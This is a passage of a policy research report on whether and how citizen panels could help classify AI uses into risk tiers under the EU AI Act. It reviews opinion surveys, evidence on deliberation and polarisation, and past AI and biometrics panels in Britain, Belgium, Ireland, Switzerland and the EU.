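- A Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members sets the questions by a two-thirds majority, appoints experts and facilitators, and follows up the results.
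- A small secretariat of parliamentary staff handles the administration.

Parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give public reasons for any it rejects.

*What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* tested this design through 17 interviews in 2023, mainly with members of the assemblies and the council. The secretariat had more power than the design intended. It drew up the list of experts, which the council had always accepted, and one council member said they would find it very hard to detect a manipulated list. The council had also asked the secretariat to track what parliament did with the recommendations, because council members lacked the time and energy to do so. Few interviewees had thought about capture, and local media paid little attention to the recommendations.

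The division of power worked at least once. Members and academic observers complained that a facilitator was steering the discussion too much, and after a meeting with all sides, the panel replaced the facilitator. There is also a rule for excluding members with conflicts of interest, but nobody has used it. These interviews record how safe people thought the panel was, so they cannot show how well it would resist a determined lobbyist. But they suggest that a volunteer council needs paid time, and perhaps its own staff, before it can check the people it supervises.

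Balanced witness lists have the best experimental support, since Finnish participants who heard both sides reached much the same views whichever side they heard first. Finding the witnesses is difficult. The Scottish organisers and those of nine comparable environmental panels paid witnesses no fees. Paying people without an employer to support them would help, although most of the Scottish witnesses thought payment would compromise them.

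Publishing the question, the briefing and the witnesses' interests lets outsiders spot an advertisement presented as evidence. This would have been a simple remedy for the Renault film. But it works only if someone checks the material and witnesses cooperate. The Scottish organisers asked for slides in advance and received none. Some panels have streamed their hearings, which at least lets a rival expert correct a false claim while the members are still deliberating.

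Letting members call witnesses goes further, because it takes part of the choice away from the organisers. The summary *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends giving participants some influence over the agenda and the choice of experts to counter pressure from the commissioning body. The objection is that members don't know on the first day whom they need to hear, and may call people who confirm what they already think. Australia's "Get to Know Nuclear" juries dealt with this by first hearing witnesses chosen for them, then picking others from a list of contributors to a public inquiry.

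A panel on Annex III could draw up a similar list from the responses to the Commission's consultation. That list would have the same imbalance, so members would also need the right to call people who never replied, such as a tenant who lost a flat because of a faulty score.

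## How lay people judge the risk of AI uses

Members of a citizen panel have opinions about AI before they hear any witnesses. There are fairly good surveys of how people sort AI uses into risk tiers, but hardly any experiments on how discussion affects those judgments.

### Forty-eight uses in four countries

For *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in Germany, France, Spain and the United States and analysed 1,413 responses. They matched the sample to each country's population on age and gender only. Participants read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and had to pass a short test on them. Each then judged four uses drawn at random from a list of 48, or about 118 ratings per use. Researchers with legal training had already classified 26 of the uses as high-risk, 10 as banned and 12 as minimal-risk under the Act.

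For each use, participants scored the risk to 13 rights and values that EU law protects, such as health, personal data, a fair trial and democracy. The scale ran from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate risk) to 6 (extreme risk). Average scores across all 48 uses ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data.

People rated the banned uses as riskier than the minimal-risk ones on most rights, but the widest gap was only 0.67 points, on the freedom to act without undue restraint or coercion. They rated banned and high-risk uses about the same on most rights.

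Participants then chose what should happen to each use. These are the rounded estimates from the study's statistical model:

| Tier under the Act | Ban it | Regulate it in some way | Leave it unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 9% | 81% | 11% |
| High risk | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Banned | 18% | 77% | 5% |

About four in five people chose the middle option in every tier. Even for the least popular of the banned uses, such as altering someone's face in a political advertisement to influence voters, only about one person in four asked for a ban. Answers differed little between the four countries. Participants also rated ten of the Act's duties, such as keeping records and testing for accuracy, as at least moderately important, again with little difference between tiers.

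Lima and colleagues conclude that the public may prefer basic rules for all AI to a system of tiers. EU data protection law takes this approach, covering all processing of personal data and requiring more where the risk is greater. Similarly, in the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI regulation, 55% of businesses but only 39% of citizens agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk AI, though the citizens were self-selected.

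The survey's answer options weaken this conclusion. Someone who wants chatbots to carry a label and someone who wants yearly inspections would both tick "regulated in some way". Three of the 12 minimal-risk uses were conversational systems, and the Act already requires providers to tell users they are talking to a machine. A participant who wanted some regulation of a small-talk chatbot therefore agreed with the Act, but the study counts that answer as disagreement.

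The evidence of low support for bans has a similar weakness. The Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm. The survey left out the harm, because mentioning it would have pushed people towards a ban, and described only a system that infers a person's income to show them targeted political advertisements. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may explain some of the reluctance. They add that one-sentence descriptions left people free to imagine quite different systems, and that some may have struggled to tell 13 rights apart. People who are unsure also tend to pick the middle of a scale, which would produce averages that vary little even if they cared a great deal about some uses.

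Participants in the study did not discuss anything, hear evidence or give reasons. Each saw only four uses, so they could not weigh one against the whole list, as a panel could. The researchers dropped any use they could not classify with confidence. That was sensible for comparing opinion with the law, but it removed the uses on which the Commission would most need a panel's opinion. Tenant screening, for example, was not among the 48.

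The survey shows that people without preparation rank the tiers in roughly the same order as the Act but do not see sharp boundaries between them. It can't show whether they would draw clearer boundaries after learning more.

### Reasons and conditions

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025 and also asked them to explain their answers. They read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI tool for legal advice but fail to agree, so another AI tool mediates the dispute in place of a human judge. Respondents rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for the advice and 3.28 for the mediation, slightly favoring the benefits in both cases.

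The Act places AI mediation in the high-risk tier and legal advice to citizens outside it, but the public's average scores for the two show no difference. In the written answers, fear of errors came first for both tasks. The next most common worry was the lack of a human element, such as empathy, for mediation, and whether the tool knew the right law for advice. Two uses can therefore get the same score for different reasons, and an accuracy test would address the worry about the law but not the one about the human element.

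Many respondents attached conditions. Some accepted AI for a simple rent dispute but not a complicated case, or for an out-of-court settlement but not a judgment. Others wanted a lawyer to check the result. This conditional acceptance is close to the idea of a high-risk tier, and a single number cannot express it. The study does not report how many respondents wanted to ban judges from using AI altogether. They were probably a minority, since the average answer leaned towards the benefits.

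The legal survey gives little support to the idea that people would judge better if they knew more about AI, although Lima and colleagues suggest teaching them. Respondents' own rating of their knowledge had no significant effect on how they weighed risks and benefits, and neither did how often they used generative AI. The strongest predictor was whether they thought AI systems were fair, but all the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation. The survey also cites research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks.

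People do not always rate different AI uses as similarly risky. A German survey of 71 AI tasks, cited in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, found that the balance of risk and benefit depended on the context. People saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. Such results depend a good deal on how many uses people see and how the survey describes them.

### Dread, control and the case for experts

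Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked lay people and experts to rate the risk of hazards such as driving and nuclear power. The experts' ratings closely followed the expected number of deaths. Lay people could estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings were also higher for hazards that inspired dread or seemed uncontrollable, involuntary or unfamiliar.

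Slovic took this to mean that lay people have a broader idea of risk than experts, one that includes legitimate concerns. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. He argues that strong emotion makes people neglect probability, and that vivid events make rare dangers seem common. A government that follows public fear may then spend heavily on a small danger and neglect a large one. Sunstein would therefore leave most risk regulation to expert agencies using cost-benefit analysis, and would give weight to the public's values but not to its factual mistakes.

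Experts have the clearest advantage over a panel where harm can be counted. For AI in medical devices, which falls under the Act's product route, an expert may be able to compare deaths and injuries with and without the software. The advantage is smaller for many of the uses in Annex III, because there is no agreed way to calculate violations of rights, and because the Act's criteria already include some of the lay concerns Slovic described, such as whether people can avoid the risk.

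Probability neglect would still threaten a panel on AI. One person's account of a wrongful arrest after a false facial match could move members more than an error rate for millions of scans. Organisers could present the two together and ask members to estimate how often the harm happens before judging how bad it is. That would at least separate factual mistakes, which an expert can correct, from value judgements.

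### Where professionals go wrong

Professionals do not find the Act's tiers easy either. In *Self-Service or Not?*, 78 employees of one large company used an online tool that turned the classification rules into a series of questions. Eleven of them applied it to an AI system from their own work while researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Difficulties arose in several places:

- People were unsure whether their software counted as an "AI system" at all.
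- The Act and EU machinery law define "safety component" differently, so someone who knew one law could misread the other without noticing.
- The product route refers to 20 EU laws, and users had to know which of them required an assessment by an outside body. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those named this one.
- Several people read the questions on banned practices as asking how somebody might misuse the system. The tool was asking about its intended use, and the misreading often led to a wrong classification.

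Uncertain employees sometimes continued with an answer that might be wrong. Only half of the observed employees who later answered a questionnaire said they felt confident using the tool on their own. People opened examples of classified systems more often than any other kind of help, and the legal text was the least useful. The study reports no error rate, so it shows where people have trouble but not how often. Its participants all worked for one company and may not be typical.

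Almost all of these difficulties concern the meaning of the law, and none concerns how serious a harm is. A citizen panel sorting products into tiers under the existing rules would run into the same problems with less background and less time, but a panel weighing one harm against another would need none of those definitions. Imagining misuse was a mistake in the employees' task, but it would help a panel write criteria, because a system can also cause harm when it is used outside its intended purpose.

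### What discussion does to opinions

The best-known evidence on opinion change comes from deliberative polls, which survey participants before and after they deliberate. A change in answers alone proves little, because the news or answering the same questions twice could have caused it. Some polls therefore also survey a control group of similar people who do not attend, and organisers compare the two groups' changes. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for using AI to extend public deliberation, and they summarise the research as showing that participants learn facts and move towards more moderate opinions. Their summary is probably generous, because they favour deliberation. Even with a control group, organisers cannot tell whether the briefing papers, the experts or the conversation caused the change.

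An experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

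Psychologists call this group polarisation. A group tends to move further in the direction it already leans, partly because its members hear mostly arguments for one side and partly because they want to fit in. But the Colorado groups were made up of like-minded people, who talked without the balanced evidence and trained facilitators that a citizen panel normally has.

In 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä examined these two differences in Finland. They recruited people from a random sample to discuss immigration, some in mixed groups and others only with people who shared their opinion. Every group received balanced information and had a moderator and rules for discussion. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in the like-minded groups, and both kinds of group learned at a similar rate.

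That experiment could not show whether the moderators and rules were responsible, since every group had them. *Samtal om svenskan*, a study of 187 Finnish speakers, comes closer to showing this because only some of its groups had a facilitator and discussion rules. Participants discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland in like-minded groups. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but not in the facilitated groups. This suggests that facilitation made the difference, although it is only one study of a language question in one country.

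Facilitation may not always be necessary. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people decided how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved the groups towards a fair division, even when their members thought alike. But classifying AI uses, unlike dividing money, has no obvious fair solution near the middle.

A shift towards a more extreme opinion can be reasonable, since someone who learns that a harm is worse than they thought should become more worried about it. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared participants in the Finnish immigration experiment who had become more extreme with those who had become more moderate. The two groups were alike in social background, knowledge and emotions. To tell learning from group pressure, researchers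 need to know people's reasons as well as their votes.

Almost any panel would be like-minded about whether AI needs rules at all. Between 89% and 95% of answers in the survey by Lima and colleagues favoured regulation or a ban, depending on the tier. Discussion among people who already lean the same way could push a panel towards stricter tiers for every use, even if the panel matched the population perfectly. The caution of panels on gene technology could fit this explanation. A panel on Annex III would need someone to argue for leaving a use unregulated, even if no member held that opinion. It would also help to ask members which of two uses deserves stricter rules, because people who agree that AI needs rules may well disagree about that.

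### Police officers and community representatives sort AI uses

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in Britain that is the closest example to a panel sorting AI uses into tiers. Small mixed groups drawn from 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics rated 13 police uses of AI green, amber or red. Green meant that police could use the system with minimal checks, amber that they could use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, and red that they should not use it. Each group had an information sheet with an example, the aims and the known risks, and wrote down its reasons and conditions. The organisers asked everyone to pay particular attention to racial bias.

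Britain is outside the EU, but the colours are roughly equivalent to minimal risk, high risk and a ban, so a comparison is possible.

| Use | Ratings by the groups | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | Red from all four groups that rated it | High risk, or banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Live facial recognition | Amber from all three groups that rated it | Banned for police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases |
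| Predicting who will become a victim | Three amber, two red | High risk |
| Recruiting officers | Amber from every group that rated it | High risk |
| Transcribing or translating statements | One green, three amber, one red | Not named in Annex III |

The groups made much sharper distinctions than the survey respondents had. They accepted facial recognition, the most notorious technology, provided that police used it only against serious crime, told the public where and how it operated, and checked it for bias. The exceptions in the Act also depend on the seriousness of the crime. The groups rejected reoffending scores because they objected to the idea itself, however good the software. Jorgensen and colleagues say participants rejected three uses outright, but only reoffending scores were red on every rating.

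Although the question was about racial bias, most groups first asked whether a tool worked, and then whether it would benefit anyone and whom. Lay people and specialists may start with different questions. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research on a crime-mapping tool in which community members were more likely than specialists to question why anyone wanted it, not only how well it ran.

The ratings for transcription depended heavily on the group, even though every group had the same sheet. The group that chose green was thinking about data security and training, while the group that chose red was thinking about officers misunderstanding Black victims. If each had been a separate panel, the authorities would have received opposite advice.

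New evidence can also make a rating out of date. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition because a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. The groups had anticipated this risk and made bias checks a condition, but the police could not have known from an "amber" rating alone when to stop.

The workshop provides limited evidence about lay panels. The organisers invited people through a police programme on race, so most participants already worked on the subject and half were police. They recorded one rating per group and none from individuals beforehand, so nobody can tell whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Every group considered the uses in the same order. Community representatives needed more encouragement to speak than police officers who knew no more about the technology, which suggests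 that status affected who spoke.

Recording people's individual opinions before a group discussion is easy and seems to help. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how teams choose between early ideas for AI products, participants rated each idea alone before placing it with the others on a chart of risk and benefit. They said this made them clearer and more confident about their opinions. The teams agreed quickly on how risky an idea was and argued more about who would benefit. With an AI teaching assistant for programming courses, for example, they debated whether the university's savings justified taking paid tutoring work away from students. If citizen panels behave the same way, organisers should leave more time to discuss benefits than they might expect to need when the question is which uses are "high risk".

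### A study that would test panels on tiers

A limited search found no study in which randomly selected people sorted AI uses into risk tiers individually, deliberated, and then sorted them again. Citizens' juries on explainable AI have considered a related question, how to weigh accuracy against explanation, but they did not assign tiers. Existing methods could fairly easily be combined to run such a study.

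Researchers would draw one pool of volunteers by stratified lottery and randomly divide it into three groups of 300. The first group would only answer the surveys. The second would also read a briefing and watch recorded witnesses. The third would do all of that and then deliberate over two weekends in 15 panels of 20, led by facilitators with the same training. At the start and end, everyone would privately sort the same 12 uses into risk tiers and give a reason for each choice. The list should include uses the Act bans, uses it lists as high risk and uses it leaves alone, as well as disputed ones such as tenant screening and debt collection. The answer choices should explain what each tier requires, so that participants don't have to guess what "regulated in some way" means.

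The number of panels matters as much as the number of people, because members of a panel influence each other. If a tenth of the variation in final opinions depends on which panel a person sat in, 300 people in panels of 20 provide only as much information as 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 103, people who never met.

The possible results point to different conclusions:

| Result | What it would suggest |
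|---|---|
| People who only saw the evidence change as much as the panels | Information does the work, and a survey with a briefing would be cheaper |
| The panels move every use to a stricter tier, including the harmless ones | Group polarisation, not better judgement |
| The panels separate the uses more clearly and agree on the disputed ones for similar reasons | A panel can speak for an informed public on this question |
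| The panels disagree with each other on the disputed uses | Any one panel's verdict depends heavily on chance |

A few dozen specialists in law, engineering and the affected industries could also judge the same evidence and estimate how often each harm occurs. Where their estimates were similar to the panel members' but they chose different tiers, the two groups would be disagreeing about values.

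Fifteen panels would be expensive, since each needs facilitators, rooms and pay for its members. Six would be a cheaper start, but with so few the researchers could detect only large effects.

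## What citizen panels on AI have recommended

Since 2019, panels of ordinary people have discussed AI or a closely related technology in Britain, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland and at EU level. Organisers did not ask any of the seven panels below to sort uses into risk tiers, but the panels' reports show whether members wanted a list of dangerous uses or rules that cover every use. The table leaves out the forums that AI companies run on their own products.

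| Panel | Convened by | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two British juries on explanation, 2019 | A health research centre and the UK's data regulator | 18 each | 5 days | Votes on four uses |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, Britain, 2020 | The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body | 50 | 60 hours | About 30 statements |
| European panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | The European Commission | 150 | 3 weekends | 23 recommendations |
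| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | The Belgian foreign ministry | 60 | 3 weekends | 9 messages |
| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, 2024 | IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | 24 | September to December | 25 recommendations |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne | 40 | 4 days | 20 proposals |
| European panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | The European Commission | About 150 | 3 weekends | 23 recommendations |

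### Accuracy against explanation in four uses

The juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), the 36 jurors considered this question for four systems, which diagnosed strokes, matched donor kidneys to patients, shortlisted job applicants and judged how likely an offender was to reoffend. For each use, the jurors chose between three versions of the system.

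| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors thought that correct results save lives and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. Accuracy mattered less to them in hiring because they doubted that any job has one best candidate and thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In the police case, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge decisions.

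Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set rules on explanation field by field instead of creating one right for all cases. Article 86 of the AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most Annex III systems, including those that sort job applicants, but not of decisions based on AI in medical devices.

The contrast between medicine and the other fields is less certain than the votes suggest, because the witnesses differed. A kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical uses. Recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two, so jurors heard from people who would use those systems but not from people the systems would assess. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. Real systems do not always require that choice, since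 a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one.

The two juries voted alike on every use except hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three versions, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Both juries had the same facilitators, materials and witnesses, so the difference probably came from who the members were and what they said to each other.

Organisers recruited both juries through advertisements, mostly on a job website, rather than by lottery. They chose from 451 applicants so that the jurors roughly matched the census and a national survey on automated decisions.

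The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, paid for part of the study and then worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context of a decision, which fits the juries' answer. Van der Veer and colleagues say their findings informed the guidance. Their team included ICO staff, who were well placed to know but also had an interest in the study looking useful.

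### What is acceptable in biometrics

Biometric technologies identify people by physical traits such as their face, voice or fingerprints. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked its council what "is or isn't OK" in using them, which is much closer to sorting uses by risk than the question the juries answered. The 50 members came from the Bristol and Manchester areas and met between February and October 2020, moving online during the pandemic. A market research agency recruited them to fit quotas, so they were not chosen by lottery either. Three smaller groups, one each for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, met before the main workshops and again afterwards to comment on the findings.

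The members' statements, set out in full in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), deal mostly with institutions rather than listing acceptable and unacceptable uses. Members wanted a law that sets the boundaries, an independent body that licenses uses, and an ethics committee that assesses all uses, including advertising. They wanted no large-scale rollout until such a law existed.

Panel members judged only a few uses directly. They rejected biometrics for social control and were uneasy about immunity passports. Cameras watching crowds outside a railway station seemed acceptable to them, but police body cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other minorities.

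Panel members wrote these statements in several small groups and never voted on them as a whole, so some contradict each other. One statement would require 99% accuracy in police uses and at least 95% elsewhere, while another would require 100% everywhere. A legislator could not turn both into a standard. Like the AI Act, the first statement sets stricter rules for some uses of the same technology than for others.

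The Institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, so the members' call to hold back large-scale use matched its own position. Its staff also gathered the evidence and found the speakers. However, an oversight group advised on balance, and a separate firm evaluated the project. The Institute's 2019 survey had found that most of the British public wanted tighter limits on facial recognition, so members might have reached the same view if another organisation had convened them.

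In November 2022 the ICO consulted members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council again, this time on its plans for regulating biometric data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*. Regulators rarely consult a panel a second time. The members considered the plans a good start but weak on enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK Citizen’s Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step*. Their main request was a single law on biometrics, which only parliament could pass. In 2025 Britain still relied on a patchwork of laws, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

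### Belgium's 60 citizens and the AI Act

The Belgian panel disputed one of the AI Act's tiers. The foreign ministry posted 16,200 letters and drew 60 people from the 1,170 who accepted, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024). Members met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European authorities and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a broad vision because they feared that technical points would soon be out of date. The EU institutions had also agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to change the text.

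The nine messages deal with work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, the EU's place in the world, global agreements and human control of AI. Members approved them almost unanimously, but admitted that they had not reached a full view on the economy and proposed a separate panel on it. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, which organised the panel, acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, notably on deepfakes and the environment, in its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024).

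Members were surprised to learn that the Act treats deepfakes as low risk and wanted them classified as high risk. The Act mainly requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Most of the remedies the panel proposed, such as labels for AI-made images, penalties for illegal deepfakes and faster detection of foreign interference, are not among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The members seem to have used "high risk" in its everyday sense of a serious danger. They also classified a technology, whereas the Act classifies uses. A deepfake can be a forged speech by a candidate or a dubbed film, and few people would want the same duties for both.

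The panel had also named fake nude images among the harms of deepfakes. The July 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes covers these images, but lawmakers said they were responding to "nudification" apps, so the overlap is not evidence that the panel influenced them.

The Act's first article names environmental protection among its aims, so the press release overstates the gap when it says that the Act does not mention AI's effect on the environment. But environmental harm alone does not allow the Commission to add a use to the high-risk tier, because the use must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The panel proposed an EU regulation under which every use of AI would be assessed against criteria such as its environmental impact and its value to society, and suppliers whose systems failed would pay a penalty. Under this test, members could accept the energy that medical AI uses but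 might penalise a trivial app. One member objected that charging polluters would mostly punish research, and another asked why AI should face such a charge when other software does not.

Members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this as confirmation that panels change people, but they had no control group, and their late change of experts may have contributed to the shift. Petit and Oleart report that experts in the first session mostly presented AI's benefits but warned about deepfakes. Deepfakes were also the one technology that members wanted to move to a stricter tier. Members may have learned something true from the warning, but different experts might have led them to a different demand.

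### What the two EU technology panels achieved

According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the Belgian panel's results were meant to inspire the EU institutions, which were not bound by them. At the closing event on 25 May 2024, the Belgian prime minister said that the results "can feed into" EU policies, and a vice-president of the Commission said they could inspire all levels of government. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* describes the event but records no specific commitment. The EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which the panel was meant to inspire, followed a month later.

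The Commission did not ask its panel on virtual worlds about risky uses either. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and another included a concern that regulation might make companies less competitive. Some members may not have had the information to go further. Experts and a comedy troupe both answered the members' early questions, and during the last weekend one member still asked what the metaverse was.

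Petit and Oleart call both panels citizenwashing. That fits what the Belgian members said about investment, since they wanted more public and private money for European AI, as the EU already did. It fits the rest of their report less well, because there they departed from official policy. They suggested taxing the profits that companies make with AI, wanted an environmental test that EU law does not contain and objected to the Act's treatment of deepfakes. The evidence that the panel changed little is stronger than the evidence that its organisers controlled what its members thought.

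### Two panels without a government sponsor

The 24 members of the Irish health jury started from the belief that AI in healthcare should "always work alongside humans, never replacing them", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. They asked for a statutory regulator to license and monitor healthcare AI and impose penalties. They also wanted a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public, and contingency plans for AI failures. The jury's convener has industry members, yet the jury asked for tough enforcement, which counts against the idea that panels simply repeat their sponsors' interests.

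The jury sent its conclusions in an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise. The chief clinical information officer of Ireland's health service, who sat on the jury's oversight panel, welcomed the emphasis on people. A positive reaction from inside the project counts for much less than a minister's answer to each of the 25 recommendations.

For the Swiss assembly, the Federal Statistical Office selected 7,000 addresses at random. A total of 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them (2.5% of those invited) offered to attend for four days, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but a weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the 40 members. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8%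 of members.

The members met in November 2025 and chose five issues themselves. Their 20 proposals include, for policymakers, a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical practice, stronger copyright and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label to certify human-made work. In the preamble, they asked for a definition of appropriate uses of AI and limits on letting AI decide by itself, but named no use that should be banned or restricted.

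Much of this agrees with the survey, in which 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly and only 10% trusted technology companies to develop it responsibly. Nobody can say how much the discussion added without each member's answers on these proposals from before and after the meetings.

One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly and funded it jointly with a foundation, and one of its professors spoke as an expert on both of the first two days. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey, so members may well have made the proposal sincerely. It would still be more convincing if another body had chosen the experts. No public authority had agreed in advance to respond to the proposals,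 which the organisers call a working basis for academic and political reflection.

### Ireland's proposed assembly and the latest European panel

In December 2025, the Irish parliament's committee on AI made 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). They include a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, and a register of AI risks across all sectors, kept by the national AI office. The committee would thus leave the list of risks to officials and have citizens discuss policy and ethics more broadly.

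The committee's second report, on 9 June 2026, repeated the call for an assembly. That day its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the government had not acted on the first request after six months, even though Geoghegan's party is part of it.

The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience finished on 22 November 2026. Recruiters went door to door in all 27 member states to find its members, according to the Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. This reaches people who would ignore a letter, but it depends on who is at home. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) puts the recruitment between 22 May and 7 June, more than three months before the first session.

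AI was one of about a dozen topics for the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, alongside social media, media literacy and preparation for crises. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) groups the recommendations into four areas, one of which is citizen participation through lifelong learning and critical thinking. Panel members handed the recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president whose duties include the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The recommendations therefore reached the right office, but less than two weeks later it is too early to judge their uptake.

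### A list of uses or rules for all AI

The panels that focused on AI or biometrics mostly asked for rules and institutions covering their whole subject, and none drew up a list of risky uses.

| Panel | Rules for the whole field | Uses treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| British juries | None, since the answer changed with the use | Explanation mattered more in hiring and policing than in medicine |
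| Biometrics Council | A law, licences, consent and openness | Stricter accuracy for police, and no use for social control |
| Belgian panel | People involved throughout AI-assisted decisions, and a test for every use | Deepfakes as high risk |
| Irish health jury | A regulator, licences and a complaints process | Not applicable, as the subject was health alone |
| Swiss assembly | A federal office, audits and limits on AI deciding alone | None named |

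This pattern fits the survey by Lima and colleagues, in which about four in five answers favoured some regulation, whatever the use's tier under the Act. The missing lists may have more to do with the form of the question than with any dislike of sorting uses into tiers. Organisers mostly asked open questions, such as how AI should develop, which invite general answers. The British jurors considered specific uses one at a time and made sharp distinctions, as did the groups that rated police uses of AI green, amber or red.

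The panels also wanted to extend some duties well beyond the high-risk tier. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but the Belgian and Irish members treated it as a principle for AI-assisted decisions in general. The Belgians thought the principle was clearest where the stakes are high, such as in medical diagnosis and loan decisions. The Act already lists credit scoring as high risk, and much diagnostic software qualifies through its product route.

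The demand to examine every use would be hard to meet. Biometrics Council members described unlocking a phone or a bank account with a face or fingerprint as uncontroversial, yet their ethics committee would have had to assess those uses along with police surveillance. An office facing thousands of applications would soon need criteria for deciding which ones get a quick look and which get a full investigation, and those criteria would look much like risk tiers.

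Sorting uses one by one also takes more time than these panels had. The British juries spent two of their five days on four uses. At that pace, the 26 high-risk uses in the survey by Lima and colleagues would take 13 days, not counting the disputed uses.

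## Ways to build a citizen panel into AI risk classification

A panel would need weeks to work through every high-risk use, so organisers would do better to give it a smaller role. It could write a binding list, set the value criteria that experts then apply, advise on a few disputed uses, or check the regulator's list and reopen an entry. The table roughly specifies each role at EU level. The fees are based on €128 for a full day, the 2019 rate in Belgium's German-speaking region.

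| Role | Powers | Timetable | Members' fees | Demands on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the list | Decides which uses enter or leave the high-risk tier | 150 people for 20 days, repeated whenever the list needs changing | €384,000 | A very close match to the population, and enough law and engineering to draft entries |
| Set the criteria | Says which harms weigh more, and officials apply the answer to each use | 100 people for 8 days every four years | €102,000 | A close match to the population, but little technical knowledge |
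| Advise on disputed uses | Recommends a tier for one or two uses, and the Commission must answer | 100 people for 6 days a year | €77,000 | A broad mix of people, and time to question witnesses |
| Check the list | Objects to an entry or a gap, which forces a fresh review | 24 people for one day a month | €37,000 a year, plus a larger panel for each reopened entry | Independence from organised interests, and an eye for omissions |

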